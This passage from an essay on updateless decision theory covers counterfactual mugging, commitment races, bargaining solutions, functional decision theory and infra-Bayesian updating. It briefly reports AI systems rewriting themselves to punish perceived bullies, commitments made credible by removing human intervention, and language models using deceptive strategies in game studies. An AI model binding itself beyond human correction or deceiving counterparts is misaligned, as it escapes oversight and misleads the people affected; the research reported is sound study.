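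Demski doesn't claim that every rational agent must meet this condition. The agent in the example gives up $4,950, judged by the original prior, for every further week in which it could have paid, so beforehand it would want to bind itself to continue. Demski has an imaginary critic raise this objection and add that UDT departs from the best action in a branch only when it has a good reason. He replies that a reason found in the prior is good only if the prior is. He also relied on the lack of a tiling theorem for UDT, and the later result for UDT 1.1 weakens that part of his reply. But the theorem applies equally to an agent that believes in lizards, so it is no reason to trust a prior.

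The critic answers that agents have to trust their own priors because, judged by those priors, no other beliefs would serve them better. This holds only for alternative beliefs that the agent can write out in full. A farmer can believe that a forecaster's probabilities are better than his own without knowing what they are, and people can believe the same about their own later beliefs.

Demski then has the critic design an AI that follows UDT and acts for humans. The AI should use the human prior, but the critic has narrowed this down to two candidates, and acting on one would be catastrophic by the standards of the other. The critic wants the AI to find out which is correct and act on it, rather than divide its probability between them forever. Demski says people are in the same position because they are still working out which prior they ought to use, so they should be updateful about that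 question even if they are updateless about coin flips.

Demski needs a standard for a "correct" prior other than accuracy, because the most accurate prior for a coin that has landed heads gives heads a probability of 1, and an agent with that prior refuses to pay. He calls a prior that meets this standard "subjectively objective" and compares it to a form of moral realism. He judges whether a coin is fair by frequencies. It is fair if it fits naturally into a series of tosses that come up heads about half the time and have no pattern the agent can exploit. A far-off digit of π fits such a series too, but it is less clear which series a given world or predictor belongs to.

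He also sketches a compromise in which the hypotheses in the prior bargain. In his example, the agent has $500, the predictor will call five times about one toss, and the bargain maximises the *product* of the agent's final wealth in the two branches.

| Times the agent pays | Wealth in the winning branch | Wealth in the mugged branch | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
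| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops, which may be closer to what many people would do. A bargain might also give Lizard World less influence because it demands too much of every other branch. Demski calls the idea hand-wavy. The mugged branch only loses by paying, so it has no reason to enter this bargain unless a larger one gives it something in return.

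### Does learning have a strategic cost?

Soto thinks that agents cannot avoid a trade-off between the benefits of learning and those of commitment. If an agent learns everything and then decides which information to use, it loses the benefit of commitment when that decision depends on what it learned. Otherwise, the decision is just another policy chosen in advance.

The trade-off would disappear if the agent could foresee every use of a fact. Suppose a certain digit of π mattered only for the mugging and for a question on a quiz show. The agent could plan to calculate the digit for the quiz and to pay the mugger regardless. Real agents can't list the uses of a fact in advance, and often can't list the facts. There is also no single scale from early to late. With three facts, an agent can choose among eight sets of facts to be updateless about, and being updateless about one coin is neither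 earlier nor later than being updateless about another.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that agents that refuse to learn did not match his understanding of updatelessness. For an updateless agent, learning means responding to new information as its past self would have wanted. It never needs to stay ignorant unless another agent deliberately punishes it for knowing something.

Soto agreed, and said he had meant the decision whether to let one's *actions* depend on a fact. Yudkowsky is right that an updateless agent can use anything it learns as an input to its policy and, judged by its prior, do at least as well as if it had stayed ignorant. But the agent must decide in advance which facts should affect its actions, and if its prior is poor, it may decide badly. Soto's trade-off is therefore about how early a state of information to choose the policy from, and free access to information doesn't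 remove it.

A commenter under *In Defense of Open Minded UDT* suggests that agents be updateless about physics but learn freely about logic. Such an agent pays when the mugger uses a coin but refuses once it has calculated the digit. It never has a strategic reason to put off a calculation, and it doesn't need a prior over impossible worlds. Soto has doubts about this type of proposal because philosophers dispute whether there is a sharp line between the two kinds of information, and because agents that follow the rule may meet others that don't.

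Soto's own suggestion is a small reasoner that chooses policies for a larger one and also learns, but much more slowly. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* likewise has a briefly run reasoner choose for one that runs longer. If Soto's small reasoner thinks that paying the mugger is right, the large one will pay for a long time, until the small one changes its mind. Soto thinks this arrangement describes real agents better than complete updatelessness does, and that any problem it leaves unsolved cannot be solved. It would behave much like an agent that satisfies Eventual Learning, but someone still has to set how fast the small reasoner learns. If the small reasoner takes a year to accept how the coin landed, the weekly mugger collects $5,200, and if it takes ten years, he collects about $52,000.

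Vladimir Nesov, who invented counterfactual mugging, suggests choosing among intermediate standpoints directly. He describes an updateless decision as one made by a less-informed agent, and there are many such agents to follow. In the original mugging, the agent needs to set aside only how the coin landed. This leaves a well-informed standpoint that its heads and tails selves share, so both can carry out the policy chosen from there. If the agent sets aside much more, it may no longer be able to work out a policy, or even to express what it wants.

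Nesov adds that the agent must pick a standpoint for reasons other than the decision it leads to. Otherwise, an agent that had seen heads would look for a standpoint that led to refusing. With a coin, the choice is easy because one fact separates the two selves. With a digit of π, an agent that sets aside only the digit can calculate it again, so it must also set aside some of its methods, and it is unclear which.

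## What happens when several agents each try to decide first?

The heads and tails selves in counterfactual mugging began as one agent and so once held the same prior, but two separate agents may never have shared one. Each may also gain by settling its policy before the other does, but if both try this, both can end up worse off than if neither had.

### Chicken

Rosa played chicken against a predictor that moved first. In ordinary chicken, both drivers choose at the same time. The table gives Ana's payoff first and Ben's second.

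| | Ben swerves | Ben drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Ana swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Ana drives straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. The game has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other doesn't, and a third in which each drives straight with probability 1/10. In the third, each loses 0.1 on average, and they crash one time in a hundred.

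Suppose Ben works out what Ana will do and then responds as best he can. If Ana is updateless and knows this about him, she compares her policies by how he would respond to each. Driving straight makes him swerve and gives her a payoff of 1, while swerving makes him drive straight and gives her −1. So she drives straight, whatever he does. Ben loses even if he had more time to think and more computing power, because his decision depends on hers and hers doesn't depend on his, which puts her earlier in logical time.

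Now suppose Ben is also updateless and reasons as Ana does. If each commits to driving straight, expecting the other to swerve, they crash. Whether they commit depends on their priors. Suppose Ana gives probability *a* to Ben responding to her choice, and 1 − *a* to his having already committed to driving straight. Committing is then worth *a* − 10(1 − *a*) to her. If she waits, she will have to swerve for a committed driver, but against another driver who waits she will break even on average if they toss a coin to decide who swerves. Waiting is therefore worth −(1 − *a*), and committing is better when *a* is above 9/10. Two drivers who both put *a* at 95% would each expect to gain 0.45 by committing, but they would crash and each lose 10.

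### Committing before thinking

Daniel Kokotajlo named this danger in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He argues that agents who care only about the consequences of their acts, and not about how their options came about, will threaten anyone who is likely to give in. They will also give in to credible threats themselves, unless they are worried about their reputation. Whoever commits first can therefore dictate terms. Each agent learns about the other at its own pace and yields at any point to the commitments it has learned of so far, so "first" doesn't refer to clock time.

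An agent can learn of a commitment without observing anything. When Ben tries to imagine how Ana will play, he is running a rough simulation of her, and he may conclude from it that she will drive straight. Just thinking about the payoffs might lead him to the same conclusion. His best response is then to swerve. If he had committed before thinking about her, she might have swerved instead. So each driver has a reason to commit before thinking about the other, although a driver who has thought less is likely to choose a worse commitment. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a bunch of commitments all at once. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he had no way to bind himself.

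Commitments can clash even when both sides mean to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely but disagree about what counts as bullying. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Suppose two farmers are dividing 90 hectares, and the first could use all of it but the second could use only 45. The Nash solution gives them 45 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first farmer 60 and the second 30, which is two thirds of each farmer's maximum. If the first insists on 60 and the second on 45, their claims total 105 hectares, 15 more than there are to divide.

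Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may fail to foresee the danger of racing to commit first, because the race pushes them to commit early, when they are less wise than they will later become. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that some commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to delegate decisions to AI agents.

A commenter on Kokotajlo's post suggested that a driver in a game of Chicken could wear a blindfold to defeat an opponent who throws away the steering wheel, since a commitment is useless unless the other side knows about it. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw away the wheel. Kokotajlo answered that putting on a blindfold is like committing to act on one's prior. If each blindfolded driver thinks there is less than a 10% chance that the other will drive straight, both drive straight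 and crash.

### A harder decision with less thought

Demski had long treated UDT as the ideal that other decision theories fall short of. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), he argues that its basic idea may be wrong for situations with more than one agent.

An agent using UDT wants the option of moving first in every game. The option is always worth having, since the agent can decide early to decide later. But to influence the others, the agent has to settle its policy quickly and simply enough for them to predict it, while also choosing something more complicated than an action. Demski calls the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision". In chicken, there are two actions, four policies that respond to the other driver's action, and 16 that respond to which of those four policies the other driver has. The next step gives 65,536, and the one after that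 gives a number with almost 20,000 digits.

When two such agents meet, each effectively has to decide without seeing the other's decision. Agents that follow other theories may also have to decide simultaneously, but they can draw on experience of how similar games have gone. This experience matters in chicken because the payoffs don't determine which equilibrium the drivers will reach. In most accounts, players reach an equilibrium by playing the game many times, in reality or in imagination, and learning from those rounds is a kind of updating.

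Demski thinks this is true even of programs that cooperate by proof. He reads FairBot as playing *grim trigger* through a series of imagined rounds. It cooperates until its opponent defects once, and then never cooperates again.

An agent can coordinate with itself more easily than with another agent. UDT 1.1 presses green on both tries because it chooses for both from one prior, whereas Ana and Ben have separate priors and neither can choose for both drivers. Demski compares their position to moral theories that ask people to choose principles from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they will be. This can produce agreement only if everyone is behind the same veil. People's beliefs are often similar because they have learned a lot about the same world. Without that learning, there is no reason to expect their priors to match.

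Players who meet often enough need less than a common prior. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) requires only that each player's prior give some probability to the other's best strategy. Such priors are hard to construct because each player's best strategy depends on its beliefs about the other's. The paper constructs them with a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the device. Bayesian players with these priors come close to a Nash equilibrium if they play a known game repeatedly. But they get there by learning, so Ana and Ben can't use this result to decide which of them should swerve today.

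Repeated play also helps in the model from *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025), where two players divide a surplus and lose it if they commit to incompatible demands. In a single meeting, no player in equilibrium commits to demanding less than the whole surplus. In the repeated game, the last division reached without conflict becomes the default. If the players are patient and commitment costs little, then in some equilibria both commit to taking half in almost every period. Unlike agents choosing from separate priors, these players have a shared history to refer to.

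### Refusing to reward stubbornness

A commenter on Demski's post argued that thinking longer doesn't leave an updateless agent open to exploitation. In a game of Chicken, the commenter said, the agent should swerve for a madman who was always going to drive straight. But it should not swerve for "a madman that used to be smart", meaning an opponent who went mad to make it swerve. If such opponents know the agent will crash into them, they have no reason to go mad.

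Another commenter tested this on the first one's own design, a powerful agent that looks for proofs of what each of its actions will earn. A human playing against it could drive straight. The agent would simulate the human, prove that they won't swerve, and swerve itself, as the first commenter agreed. To punish the human's decision, the agent would have to set aside something it had proved, so the reply depends on the kind of logical updatelessness that nobody yet knows how to define in general.

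Yudkowsky gives a more exact version of the reply for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and both get nothing if the other refuses. Suppose Yudkowsky is the responder and thinks $5 each is fair, but the proposer demands $6. He accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the proposer expects slightly less than $5 and would have done better to ask for $5. Committing to the demand earlier doesn't help. If someone demands $6 anyway, Yudkowsky's expected payoff is about $3.33, compared to the $4 he would get by always accepting.

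The policy deters only proposers who take it into account. Derek Parfit described the risk in 1984 with a story about two men on an island. One enslaves the other by threatening to blow them both up. The slave makes himself into someone who visibly ignores threats, which should end his slavery. But the other man forgets this for a moment and repeats the threat to get a coconut. The slave ignores it, and both men die. An agent that commits before considering how others will respond is as dangerous as the forgetful man.

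*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025; "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence) argued that each side can commit to a fair share before looking at what the other has done. Its author later noticed a possible flaw that raises the same difficulty. An agent could make an exception for opponents that became stubborn without foreseeing the exception. Yielding to them avoids a fight, and the exception can't have encouraged their stubbornness, since they didn't know about it. But if agents make this exception, becoming stubborn in ignorance is a winning strategy again.

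The post also proposes a way to limit the damage when commitments clash. Each side subtracts its own demand from the total and destroys anything the other takes beyond that remainder. It also destroys a further half point of the other's share for every point its own final share falls short of its demand. If both demand 51% of a pie, each ends up with 47%, and if both demand 60%, each ends up with 20%. The farmers who claimed 60 and 45 hectares would keep 30 and 15, wasting half the land instead of all of it. This works only if both sides have adopted the same punishment rule.

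Agents may also disagree about what deserves punishment. Soto points out that the proposer in the ultimatum game can copy Yudkowsky's method and punish anyone whose idea of fairness differs from hers. Yudkowsky doubts that sufficiently intelligent agents would play this way. Soto replies that this view is already an idea of fairness, which agents with different early beliefs may not share. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) grants that updatelessness may stop agents from overlooking basic contingencies. It denies that this removes their incentive to limit how much their decisions depend on one another's, and that incentive leads to incompatible demands.

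I think the replies show that racing to commit first is a bad strategy against opponents who understand them, but they don't make it safe to meet an opponent who committed before thinking it through.

### Finding something to agree on

Nesov suggests that two agents can coordinate without predicting each other in detail if both follow a third calculation that is simple enough for both to know well. He calls it an *adjudicator*. A traffic light could be the adjudicator for Ana and Ben. It would show green to one of them at random and red to the other. If each expects the other to obey, neither gains by disobeying. If both obey, they never crash, and they break even on average.

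The adjudicator is built from what the agents know in common, so it gives them a shared standpoint even if their priors differ. They have to accept it before they know what it will decide. They also have to know that both will obey it. This requires them to do some thinking about each other, and a driver who fears losing the race may refuse to think that far.

Conditional commitments are another way to agree. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* explains why they can succeed where simpler commitments fail.

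As this 2025 paper notes, no unconditional commitment by one player leads to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation becomes stable if each player commits to cooperating on condition that the other does the same. But commitments can refer to other commitments without end, so the players may face infinitely many options, which is Demski's problem of complexity again.

Less agreement is needed for a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, Ana and Ben could fit bumpers that reduce the loss from a crash from 10 to 3, but keep choosing as if it were still 10. If they let the smaller loss affect their choices, each would commit to driving straight once *a* was above 2/3, instead of 9/10, and they would crash more often. They don't have to agree on who should swerve, but they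 have to agree on the bumpers before either makes a commitment that rules them out. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) plans tests of whether AI models reason or behave in ways that would rule out such improvements.

Language models already reason about commitment. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude did so explicitly in 85% of games, Gemini in 71% and GPT-5.2 in 62%. Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns, and GPT-5.2 never did. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had models write programs that play against each other with their code visible, and found cooperative, payoff-maximising and deceptive strategies. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models from different companies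 differ in how they cooperate, so they cannot assume they share an idea of fairness. But these results give little evidence about whether a model would commit itself before thinking about its opponent, because a model that weighs its opponent's credibility during a crisis is already thinking about that opponent.

### Knowing who is first

An agent can record the order of its own calculations. Its earlier and later stages also have the same goals, so letting an early stage choose the policy is risky only because that stage may choose badly. Ana has no such record of how her calculations are ordered relative to Ben's. Even if she knows that she has calculated for a hundred steps, she can't infer from that whether his decision depends on hers. To find out, she has to examine his reasoning, and her decision may then depend on his.

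An unreliable signal of who is first can leave both drivers worse off than no signal. Suppose each driver gets a private signal that is right with probability *r*, independently of the other's, and both follow the policy "drive straight if first, swerve if second". They crash when both get the signal "first", which happens with probability *r*(1 − *r*). At *r* = 0.9, each loses 0.9 on average, nine times as much as in the equilibrium where they randomise without a signal. To do as well as in that equilibrium, they need signals that are right almost 99% of the time. The absent-minded driver gained from road signs that were right 90% of the time, and if the signs had been too unreliable to help, he could have chosen a plan that ignored them at both junctions. Ana can't choose such a plan for both drivers, because Ben decides whether to follow his own signal.

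## Can an agent that keeps track of its position get the same results?

An updateless agent can be stuck with a poor prior, so an agent that could update freely and still do well in problems where updating usually hurts would be convenient. Three such problems make a good test: the driver in the desert, counterfactual mugging with a coin, and counterfactual mugging with a digit of π that the agent has since calculated. An agent that simply updates, whether it uses CDT or EDT, refuses to pay in all three. Several procedures do better by keeping part of what updating discards.

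### Forgetting what depends on the choice

In Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, an agent treats its choice as the output of its decision algorithm and asks what would follow from each possible output. This includes what a predictor would expect, if the predictor computes the same algorithm. *Operationalizing FDT* (2026) tries to turn this idea into exact instructions.

The agent first draws a graph of facts, including the results of calculations, with arrows from each fact to those that depend on it. For the traveller, one fact is whether his algorithm pays on arrival. An arrow runs from it to the driver's judgement, and another from her judgement to his being in the city. To evaluate paying, he sets that first fact to "yes" and follows the arrows.

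A CDT agent does much the same with a graph of physical causes. It cuts the arrows that lead into its action, sets the action, and works out what follows. Everything downstream of the action lies in the future, so the agent can't have observed any of it. On the logical graph, however, an agent can already have observed something downstream of its choice. The traveller, for example, sees that he is in the city, which is downstream of his choice. If he keeps that observation fixed when he decides, paying only loses him money, so he refuses.

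*Operationalizing FDT* therefore has the agent forget the value of everything downstream before it sets the node. If rescue is worth 1,000 and paying costs 1, "yes" leads to a total of 999 and "no" leads to 0, so the traveller pays even if he made no prior commitment.

He pays because he forgets what is downstream, whether or not he cuts any arrows. An EDT agent, which cuts none, would also pay if it first forgot the same things. Cutting makes a difference if an agent finds a proof that it will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. An agent that cuts no arrows burns the money because doing so would be evidence that it will survive, while an agent that cuts them doesn't, because it sees that burning the money wouldn't help it survive. *Operationalizing FDT* leaves open which version is better, and doubts that an agent following its rules could ever find such a proof.

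The agent forgets only what depends on its choice, and the digit of π doesn't depend on whether it pays the $100. If it has already worked out that the digit is even, it still knows this after the forgetting, so it refuses to pay. It would pay only if it had separately committed to deciding from its earlier uncertainty about the digit.

The coin doesn't depend on the choice either, so forgetting doesn't help with the ordinary mugging. The agent pays in that case because it follows another rule in the post, never to update on observations.

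This rule prevents the double counting that made the EDT thirder overpay for her ticket in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Functional decision theory also evaluates one choice by the combined effects of what several copies do, so it would double count in the same way if combined with thirding. The proposed remedy is to leave the agent's probabilities about the world at their prior values. The agent still takes an umbrella when it sees black clouds, as any updateless agent would.

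The remedy has to distinguish calculating from observing. If the agent works out the digit in its head, that counts as a logical argument, so it updates and refuses to pay the mugger. If it reads the digit off a calculator, that counts as an observation, so its probability stays at one half and it pays. *Operationalizing FDT* calls this distinction "arbitrary and ugly". The resulting agent keeps track of how much it has calculated but judges its policies as if it had observed nothing.

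It is also unclear how to draw the arrows. A causal graph implies that some variables carry no information about each other once a third is known, and statisticians can check this against the probabilities. The post applies the same test to mathematical facts. But an agent that already knows two facts gives both a probability of 1, so the test can't detect a connection between them. The agent could instead use its probabilities from an earlier stage of reasoning, such as an earlier day of a logical inductor. Or it could count two facts as connected if a proof of one shortens the proof of the other, as a proof that 17 × 24 is 408 makes it quicker to prove that 34 × 24 is 816. A commenter objected that this proof-length test can only detect facts that support each other, since one proof never makes another harder to find. Either way, the agent starts with an intuitive guess at the graph and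 corrects it.

For an agent that wants to update, CDT has the advantages that it needs no such graph and works well with thirding. The post still rejects it, partly because of the following case. Someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances. Each copy can press a green button, which costs the agent $1 per press, and the agent gets $1,000 if at least two copies press. If all three press, it gains $997. But a CDT agent gains by pressing only if exactly one of the other two presses, and it knows that they always act alike, so it doesn't press and gets nothing. A commenter replied that if the copies could randomise independently, CDT would give them no reason to depart from the best policy. However, CDT would also give them no reason to depart from a policy of never pressing.

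### Binding oneself from now on

An agent that updates can foresee that it will later act in ways it now disapproves of. It can't list every problem it will meet, but it can commit in general to doing whatever it would now choose to commit to if it knew about the problem. Decision theorists call the resulting agent the "son of" the original, so a CDT agent that makes this commitment becomes *son of CDT*. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* describes what such an agent will and won't do.

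An agent that binds itself in March will pay a mugger who first studies it in April, because paying had an expected value of $450 given the agent's beliefs in March. It also pays when the mugger uses a digit of π, if it hadn't calculated the digit by March. A traveller who binds himself before he meets the driver gets his lift.

The results change if the mugger made its prediction in February. Son of CDT refuses to pay, reasoning that nothing it did in March could have affected the prediction, so a policy of paying had an expected cost of $50 and no benefit. Son of EDT pays, because its commitment in March was evidence of what the mugger had predicted. If the agent already knew in March how the coin had landed, neither version pays. An agent whose first experience is the mugger's request has had no chance to commit, so it has no such reason to pay.

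A commitment preserves the agent's interest only in outcomes that were still open when the agent made it, so two agents with the same goals may treat the same mugger differently because one committed a month before the other. Judging policies by a prior from before all observations removes this cut-off.

Another complaint is that the approach makes a CDT agent hard to predict, because we have to work out what it would turn itself into and then what that new agent would do. One reply is that if we trust an agent's decisions, we should trust its decision to replace itself, and if we don't, we shouldn't rely on it at all.

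For calculations, binding a successor is nearly the same as being updateless. An agent that gains computing power over time can choose early which program it will run later, as it does in policy selection.

### Keeping faith with a past self

A 2026 proposal treats this dependence on an earlier self as a strength. Defenders of updatelessness would stop presenting it as a theory of rational choice. Decision theory would study which choices are rational, and a separate subject would study how people should bind their later selves to act irrationally. Someone who sees the bomb in the left-hand box and takes that box anyway would be staying loyal to their past self, as people do when they keep promises that have become burdensome. Defenders would then not have to argue that burning to death is in that person's interest, or that other branches exist.

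According to the proposal, people can bind themselves in this way because they already do it on a small scale. For example, telling yourself in the evening to get up early can get you out of bed the next morning. DiGiovanni replied to such examples that the later self has its own reasons to cooperate. In the bomb case, the only such reason would be how bad it feels to break the promise. If that feeling is strong enough to make the person take the left-hand box, the promise has changed what they want, and an ordinary updating theory would recommend the same box.

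According to the proposal, it is good by definition to commit to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to. This is convincing for predictions that nobody has made yet. But a CDT agent that makes this commitment in March gains nothing, and expects to lose $50, by extending it to the mugger who studied the agent in February. According to the proposal, this exception hardly matters for humans, since nobody has modelled them closely enough to foresee which version of the commitment they would later make. A computer program can't rely on this if a blackmailer has its original source code.

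### Perhaps this is the simulation

An agent that never had the chance to bind itself may have another reason to pay. Suppose the mugger predicts the agent by simulating it, does so only when the coin lands tails, and tells the simulation that the coin landed heads. Then there is one request for money however the coin lands, made to the real agent on heads and to the simulation on tails. An agent that hears the request should give each possibility a probability of one half. If it cares about what the real agent receives, paying is worth

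½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100 = $450.

This is exactly what the policy was worth in advance, although the agent has updated on everything it has seen.

The agreement is fragile. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* points out that the mugger is no longer honest, since it lies to the simulation. If fully simulating the agent takes too much computation, the mugger may run a rougher model that chooses differently. Or it could simulate an agent that reasons the same way but has other goals. If the original wants paper clips and the simulation wants staplers, a CDT agent has no reason to pay for the other's benefit.

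The argument is also little help in the other two tests. The driver judges the traveller by his face, so the traveller has no reason to wonder whether he is a simulation. An agent that has calculated the digit knows that it isn't the simulation, unless the mugger has tampered with its calculation.

### Carrying the excluded branches along

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began developing in 2020, has an update rule that keeps a record of what the agent expected to earn in branches it has ruled out. They designed the theory for agents too small to hold a true description of the world among their hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, with no probabilities attached to the members, and the agent values each policy by its worst result across the set.

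Each distribution μ comes with a number *b*, called the offset. When the agent observes an event L, it changes the pair as follows:

(μ, *b*) → (μ restricted to L, *b* + the expected payoff outside L).

A Bayesian would discard the second quantity, but the infra-Bayesian agent adds it to the value of whatever can still happen and then rescales the results.

Suppose a bag holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black and yellow in an unknown mixture. One ball will be drawn, and a winning bet pays $90. A bet on "black or yellow" has an expected value of exactly $60, since 60 of the 90 balls win. The expected value of a bet on "red or yellow" could be as low as $30, because there may be no yellow balls. A cautious agent plans to take the first bet, but may switch to the second when it learns that the ball is not yellow.

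If the agent conditions each possible mixture on this news in the ordinary way, black might now have no chance of winning, while red has a chance of at least one in three, so the agent switches to red. The infra-Bayesian agent remembers that yellow would have won under either bet. If there are *y* yellow balls, this adds an offset of *y* dollars to each bet. Black is then worth (60 − *y*) + *y*, which is always $60, and red is worth 30 + *y*, which may be as little as $30, so the infra-Bayesian agent keeps to its plan.

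Galanis noted that people who treat unknown odds differently from known ones must give up either consequentialism or dynamic consistency. The infra-Bayesian agent gives up consequentialism, because its choice after the draw depends on what each bet would have paid on yellow. An updateless agent also gives up consequentialism in the mugging, and the offset shows how. The table below applies the rule to the traveller when he arrives in the city and to the mugging victim after heads, before any rescaling.

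| Policy | Value still open | Value in the offset | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller pays | −$990 | −$10,000 | −$10,990 |
| Traveller refuses | $0 | −$990,000 | −$990,000 |
| Mugging victim pays | −$50 | +$500 | +$450 |
| Mugging victim refuses | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The totals equal the values the policies had in advance, so both agents pay. But this takes more bookkeeping than in the bag example, where one offset for each mixture was enough because yellow paid the same under both bets. In the mugging, the payoff on tails depends on the policy, so the agent has to keep a separate account for each policy and rescale them all together. If it instead reset each account to zero, it would lose the offsets, compare a loss of $100 with a loss of nothing, and refuse to pay.

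The digit raises the same difficulty as before. The offset can include a prize for an odd digit only if the agent's hypotheses included what would happen in that case, and the update rule doesn't supply that information.

An agent that cared somewhat less about branches its observations exclude might also give the offset less than full weight. The traveller would still pay if he gave it only about 0.1% of its full weight. The mugging victim would pay only if the weight were above 10%, or above two thirds if the prize were only $150. Such an agent could pay the driver and refuse most muggers, but it would sometimes depart from the policy that was best in advance.

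### An infra-Bayesian agent in practice

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind for simple repeated choices. It stores only the corner points of each set of distributions, to keep the computation manageable. Given a single distribution, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent in four test environments.

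The Newcomb test used $1 in the transparent box and $10 in the opaque one. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the opaque box is worth 10α dollars on average and taking both is worth 11 − 10α, so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose how often to take one box, and the predictor had access to that policy. Over 1,000 episodes at each level of accuracy, the agent consistently selected the best policy, switching from two boxes to one at 0.55.

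This result provides little evidence about updating, because the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start and had nothing to learn that would change its beliefs. It compared whole policies by their expected value, as an updateless agent would. Aryal and colleagues note that an EDT agent would also take one box. They did not test the hitchhiker or either form of the mugging, where an agent learns which branch it is in before choosing.

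Two other experiments tested caution. In the first, one lever paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities could change at every step in ways the agent couldn't predict. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second lever, which guaranteed it an average of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some of them chose the first lever. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would have chosen the second.

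In the second experiment, the two levers paid out 30% and 70% of the time. In "risky" worlds, the better lever also sometimes cost the agent 1,000. Aryal and colleagues measured *regret*, which is how far an agent's expected earnings fell below what it could have earned if it had known which world it was in.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
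| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with an accurate prior when most worlds were risky, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Worst-case reasoning thus protects an agent from a bad prior, but the infra-Bayesian agent did much worse than the accurate Bayesian when most worlds were safe. Whether an agent's update rule makes it stick to its plans is a separate question.

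### Accepting the lower value

The remaining option is to update fully and accept the consequences. Some support for this comes from the idea that an agent's model of the world shouldn't contain things she knows to be false. In *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, Herrmann (2023) looks for a theory in which an agent can see herself as both a decision-maker and part of nature. Herrmann requires that the agent's model include all her own reasoning and contain only what she thinks may be the case. It can include gods and magic unless she is certain there are none. Herrmann argues that Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, the best-known form of EDT, meets the second requirement and comes close to meeting the first.

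If an agent reapplied the second condition after every observation, she would no longer consider tails after seeing heads, or an odd digit after calculating an even one. Counterfactual mugging would then be easy, and she would refuse to pay in both versions. But the condition doesn't require her to refuse, because an agent who chose her policy before the toss was choosing among things she thought possible at the time.

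Such an agent can still keep track of the time. In a comment on how to model changing beliefs, Herrmann recommends giving a word like "today" a precise meaning for the agent, so that she can treat it as an event and assign it a probability. The agent then has beliefs about her position, as she does about other things, and her standpoint changes whenever she learns more about it.

The procedures compare as follows.

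| Procedure | Driver in the desert | Mugging with a coin | Mugging with a calculated digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets what is downstream, and never updates on observations | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| Bound itself before the prediction and before learning the result | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Thinks it may be the predictor's simulation | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
| Keeps an offset for every policy | Pays | Pays | Pays if its hypotheses covered an odd digit |
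| Updates fully and has not bound itself | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

Judged in advance, full updating costs the mugging victim $450 and the traveller $979,010. Demski and colleagues add that an agent that fully updates can't deter an attack by threatening to retaliate if retaliating would leave it worse off, since everyone knows it won't follow through. Defenders of full updating accept such losses. Schwarz, for example, thinks it is rational to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, although most people who do so leave with only $1,000.

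An agent that fully updates also has an advantage when its prior is poor. It refuses every mugger, so it can't lose money on a gamble whose odds its prior gets wrong.

Full updating is harder to defend when it leaves an agent worse off however the coin lands. In a variant called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, the predictor asks for $100 on both heads and tails. In either case, it then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 for certain. A CDT agent that has seen heads reasons that paying can't affect what it would have done on tails, so it refuses. It reasons the same way on tails, so it gets nothing in either case.

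An agent can avoid this loss and still update. An EDT agent that has seen heads can take its willingness to pay now as evidence that it would also have paid on tails. It then expects to receive the $10,000 in the branch it is in, so it pays. In the original mugging, such evidence doesn't help, because the prize exists only in the branch the agent has ruled out.
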